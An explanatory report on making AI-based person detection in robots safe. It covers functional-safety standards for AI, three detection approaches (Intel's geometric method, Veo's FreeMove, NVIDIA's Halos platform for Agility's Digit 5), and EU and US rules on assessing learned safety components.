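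Pras Velagapudi, Agility's chief technology officer, says in TecnoAndroid's *Digit 5 di Agility Robotics si accovaccia per evitare gli urti* that the company is building a safety case for its Digit 5 humanoid. A video of Digit crouching as someone approaches would add little to that case. Koetsier (2026), in *Humanoid Robots Are Leaving Safety Cages. Proving Actual Safety Is Harder*, points out that a polished demonstration shows nothing about the rare, messy conditions that determine whether a robot is safe, because it is filmed in ideal ones. In the same article, Erikk Cass of iMerit argues that companies should instead show how they learn from each failure. iMerit sells data services for training AI, so Cass has an interest in that conclusion, but the 3/n rule supports the criticism of demonstrations, and one clean run is compatible with a failure rate of up to 95 per cent.

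*Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life* (Sárosi, 2025) reviewed 121 studies and found that most dealt with physical safety, while fewer addressed standards. It also found that researchers were slow to take up the key safety standards.

### Standards for AI in a safety function

A neural network makes the second claim in the safety case harder to support, because no engineer can read its millions of learned numbers and predict which scenes it will get wrong. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), also known as TR 5469, describes the risks and the available methods for three uses of AI:

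- AI can form part of the safety function, as when a neural network detects a person and triggers the stop.
- A conventional safety function can protect people from equipment that AI controls, as in Kulkarni and colleagues' cage.
- Engineers can use AI to develop a safety function, as Huang, Zhang and colleagues did when a language model helped turn a standard into a formula.

TR 5469 also divides AI technology into three classes. Existing safety standards are sufficient for the first class. The second needs additional methods, which engineers can identify, and the third has no known set of adequate methods. A small, thoroughly tested network with a narrow task might fall into the second class, but a general vision-language model that decides when to stop would be much harder to place there. Because TR 5469 is a technical report, it contains no requirements that a product could meet or fail.

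Its intended successor, TS 22440, will contain them. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* lists Part 1, "Requirements", as a project registered in May 2024. Part 2 gives guidance and Part 3 examples. According to BSI's *New Work Item Proposal*, the guidance keeps the same three uses of AI and covers all types of AI, with specific details on machine learning and some discussion of how security threats affect safety.

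The ISO/IEC specification is unfinished. ISO/IEC closed the comment period on a committee draft of Part 3 on 11 April 2026, and in June the chipmaker NVIDIA, which convenes the work, still described the specification as emerging. Anyone building a learned person detector today therefore has published advice to follow but no finished international requirements written for such detectors.

### Three ways to detect people

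Some companies have responded to this gap by avoiding AI in the safety function, some by making the system operate as if a person is present, and others by trying to build an AI platform that certifiers will accept.

#### Simple geometry

Buerkle and Oboril, in *Robots Meet Humans*, describe Intel Labs algorithms that use a depth camera but no AI. For a mobile robot, the software sorts the measured points into ground, objects high enough to drive under, and possible obstacles. It groups the obstacle points and checks whether the robot can stop in time at its current speed. If it can't, the software triggers an emergency stop.

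The Intel software can recognise a ramp as ground and still stop for a low object on it, which solves a problem with flat laser scanners. A horizontal beam 15 cm above the floor meets a ramp that rises 10 cm per metre at a point 1.5 metres beyond the foot of the ramp. With a trigger distance of 1.9 metres, the storeroom robot would stop 0.4 metres before the ramp. Raising the scanner to 20 cm would let the robot reach the ramp, but the scanner would then miss anything lower than 20 cm, like the steps that the CLASH robot hit.

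A second algorithm, for robot arms, learns which measured points belong to the fixed background and slows or stops the arm when anything else comes near. It updates the background as the room changes, which should reduce false stops for a carton someone has put down. However, a designer would have to make sure the algorithm does not also treat a person who stands still for a long time as background.

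Buerkle and Oboril call the algorithms "safety certifiable" because they don't need AI. The term means that a certifier could approve them, not that one has. An engineer can follow every step from the depth map to the brakes, which makes the software much easier to assess than a neural network. But errors in the depth map can still cause false and missed stops, even when the geometric calculations are correct.

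#### Human until proven otherwise

Veo took a more cautious approach with FreeMove. Vu explains that algorithms that label people in images are not necessarily reliable enough for a safeguard, so FreeMove treats every space as "human until proven otherwise". Any object large enough to contain a person counts as a person unless someone identified it as a workpiece during setup.

The software also classifies space as empty, occupied or unknown, and treats unknown space as occupied. A space counts as empty only if the cameras detect something behind it. It is unknown if dark jeans return too little light for a reading or the robot arm blocks the view. With an ordinary depth camera, the depth map might have a hole there and the robot might continue.

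This rule is sound for missing readings, and it removes the risk that a classifier will mistake a person for a carton. It doesn't help when a high-confidence reading overestimates distance. If a camera places a person's chest at four metres instead of one, the view appears clear up to four metres, so the software counts that space as empty, including where the person is standing. Vu's claim that the system "never has the chance to fail to recognize a human" is therefore too strong.

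The rule suits a factory cell, where engineers control what enters and can place cameras on all sides. It would cause many more false stops in the storeroom. Suppose a stack of cartons 0.4 metres deep stands one metre ahead, partly beside the robot's route. Labelling the stack as cartons moves the nearest place a person could be from 1.0 to only 1.4 metres away, because the hidden floor behind the stack still counts as occupied. That is within the trigger distance of 1.9 metres. The robot would be right to allow for someone behind the stack, but it would have to stop for nearly every stack in the room.

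#### An AI platform with safety hardware

NVIDIA (2026) announced Halos for Robotics on 22 June. It combines a computer, an operating system and an inspection programme for robots that use AI. Agility is the first company to use it. The platform's computer, IGX Thor, has a "safety island" with its own power, clocks and connections, physically separate from the main processor. More than 22,000 built-in mechanisms check for hardware faults, and designers can run a calculation on two different kinds of processor and compare the results.

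NVIDIA calls the safety island "SIL 3 capable". SIL 3 is a level in IEC 61508, a general standard for safety-related electronics. It requires fewer than 0.1 dangerous failures per million hours, the same limit as performance level e. "Capable" means a designer can use the part in a SIL 3 system if the rest of the system also qualifies.

The announcement covers parts at very different stages of approval, which the table separates using NVIDIA's own descriptions and Velagapudi's.

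| Part | Status |
|---|---|
| Halos Core, the operating system | Certified to automotive safety standards, with early access for robot makers |
| IGX Thor's safety island | "SIL 3 capable" |
| Inspection lab | Accredited to inspect systems and prepare companies for certification by others |
| Software for building robot applications | Available, but not yet for safety use |
| Agility's human detection | In development, using IGX Thor and Halos |
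| Digit 5's safety case | In preparation, with early customer access due in the first half of 2027 |

The US accreditation board ANAB accredited the lab, but this does not certify the robots that pass through it. Agility will still need a body such as TÜV Rheinland or UL Solutions to assess the finished system. NVIDIA is also helping to write TS 22440, which sets rules for products like its own, although other companies and national standards bodies take part.

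Halos deals mainly with the computer. If Agility's network mistakes a crouching person for a carton, the safety island can confirm that the processor ran the network correctly. Running the same network on a second processor would give the same wrong answer. Agility therefore has to show separately how often its human detection fails and in what conditions, but it has published no such figures. Velagapudi would say only that the sensors are a few different types based on vision.

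NVIDIA also offers a design that adds cameras around the workplace. This could reduce false stops caused by hidden space, because a wall camera may show that nobody is behind the cartons. The robot would then need a safe response for when a wall camera fails or the network connection drops.

The first two approaches work well together, since a simple geometric check can classify anything unexplained as a person. For a slow, stable robot like the one in the storeroom, that combination is the easiest to defend today, provided the owner can accept the false stops. Learned detection is more useful for a humanoid, because each unnecessary stop carries its own risk.

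### What European law requires

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), known as the Machinery Regulation, replaces the Machinery Directive from 20 January 2027. It treats software sold separately to perform a safety function as a safety component. It also covers safety systems built into a machine, but excludes robots designed specifically for temporary research use in laboratories.

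If a product uses "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches" to ensure a safety function, a notified body, an independent organisation authorised to assess products, must assess it before it goes on the market. The European Parliament's *Regulation on machinery products* lists such components among six categories that require third-party assessment because of their higher risk. The rule for conventional laser scanners is less strict. According to draft minutes of the Machinery Expert Group (2026), which advises the European Commission, makers of products in the scanner's category can declare compliance themselves if they fully apply harmonised standards that cover all the relevant requirements.

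| Product | Who assesses it |
|---|---|
| Conventional device that detects people | The maker, if suitable harmonised standards exist and the maker applies them fully; otherwise a notified body |
| Self-evolving safety component sold separately | A notified body |
| Machine with a self-evolving safety system built in | A notified body, for the built-in system |

For the last row, the European Co-ordination of Notified Bodies for Machinery's *Horizontal Recommendation for Use Sheets (RfUs)* (2026) state that the notified body assesses only the embedded system, not the complete machine. A certificate for a robot's person detector may therefore provide no evidence that the robot's brakes can stop a full load on a polished floor.

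#### What counts as self-evolving

The Regulation does not define "self-evolving behaviour". Most neural networks learn before sale and stay fixed afterwards, so it matters a great deal whether the term covers them. Intertek (2025) argues that it does, because a fixed network's behaviour still comes from learning and can be hard to predict. Intertek sells testing and certification, so it would gain business from this reading.

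The Regulation's wording gives some support to the narrower reading, because it requires makers to consider hazards that may arise over a machine's life as an "intended evolution" of its behaviour, which sounds more like change after sale. But the reasons for outside assessment include uncertainty about how to judge the risks of new technology, which also applies to fixed networks.

Official guidance has not yet settled the matter. The Commission published four chapters of its guide in autumn 2026, but IBF Solutions' *Guide to application of the Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* reports that in October the editors had not fully agreed on the draft covering AI safety functions. Even when finished, the Commission's guide will not be legally binding. A company about to sell a robot with a fixed person-detecting network would be wise to plan for assessment by a notified body.

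#### Duties that affect the safety stop

All control systems must keep their safety functions within limits that the manufacturer sets in its risk assessment. Neither the machine nor its operator may change settings if that could create a hazard, including while the machine is learning. An adaptive margin like the one in *CoCoNav* would therefore need a minimum that the software cannot reduce. Protective devices must also remain fully effective or give a stop command, so the robot must stop if its depth camera freezes.

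Self-evolving systems that work with some autonomy must also stay within their defined task and movement space, and it must be possible to correct them at all times. Their software-based safety systems must record data on safety-related decisions and keep it for one year.

The Regulation does not specify whether those records must include the depth maps. At two bytes per pixel, a camera recording 640 by 480 pixels at 30 frames per second would produce about 130 terabytes in 2,000 working hours. Saving only one second around each stop would take about 0.7 terabytes at 20 stops an hour. That would be enough to investigate false stops, but it would omit cases where the robot should have stopped and didn't. A better rule would also save the data whenever a person came unusually close.

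The Regulation defines a "substantial modification" as one that the manufacturer did not foresee or plan, that creates or increases a risk, and that requires certain new protective measures. A manufacturer's planned monthly update may fall outside this definition even if it replaces the depth network and makes all the old test results irrelevant. The manufacturer still has to ensure that the product meets the safety requirements, so it shouldn't use this definition to decide when to test again.

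#### The 2026 changes

On 27 July 2026, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the Digital Omnibus on AI, removed machinery from the direct scope of the AI Act's detailed requirements for high-risk AI. High-risk AI in machinery would otherwise have had to meet the detailed requirements of both the AI Act and the Machinery Regulation. The Commission must write requirements equivalent to the AI Act's into the Machinery Regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028. Until machinery standards for AI are ready, makers can use AI Act standards to show compliance.

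EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) says that this reorganises the obligations rather than removing them, and that the result will depend on what the Commission writes. The start date for the Machinery Regulation itself did not change.

Social Europe's *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe's Workers* criticises the change for leaving a two-year gap. Its example is a forklift whose AI fails to brake for a worker who steps out from behind some boxes, with no record to show why. The gap is real, but keeping machinery under the AI Act would not have closed it sooner, because the same Omnibus postponed the Act's requirements for high-risk products to August 2028. The Machinery Regulation also requires records that would cover some such failures, but makers have to keep them only to show national authorities that a machine complies, so the forklift driver might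 never see them.

Several industry associations also wanted to postpone third-party assessment of AI safety components until at least 24 months after the Commission finishes the relevant guidance. The European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) opposed the delay, and the Omnibus did not include it.

### The position in the United States

No US federal agency approves a factory robot or its person detector before sale. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) has no standard specifically for robots, so it applies general rules on guarding machinery and the employer's duty to keep the workplace free of recognised serious hazards. ANSI/A3 R15.06, the US version of ISO 10218, is voluntary, but a company that ignored it could find that hard to defend after an accident. Customers and insurers may still insist on certification.

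A US warehouse can therefore use a robot with a learned safety stop without any outside assessment of the neural network. The warehouse's managers are still responsible for the workers around the robot, but they may not know how often it fails to stop when it should unless they ask the manufacturer for test results or run the tests themselves.
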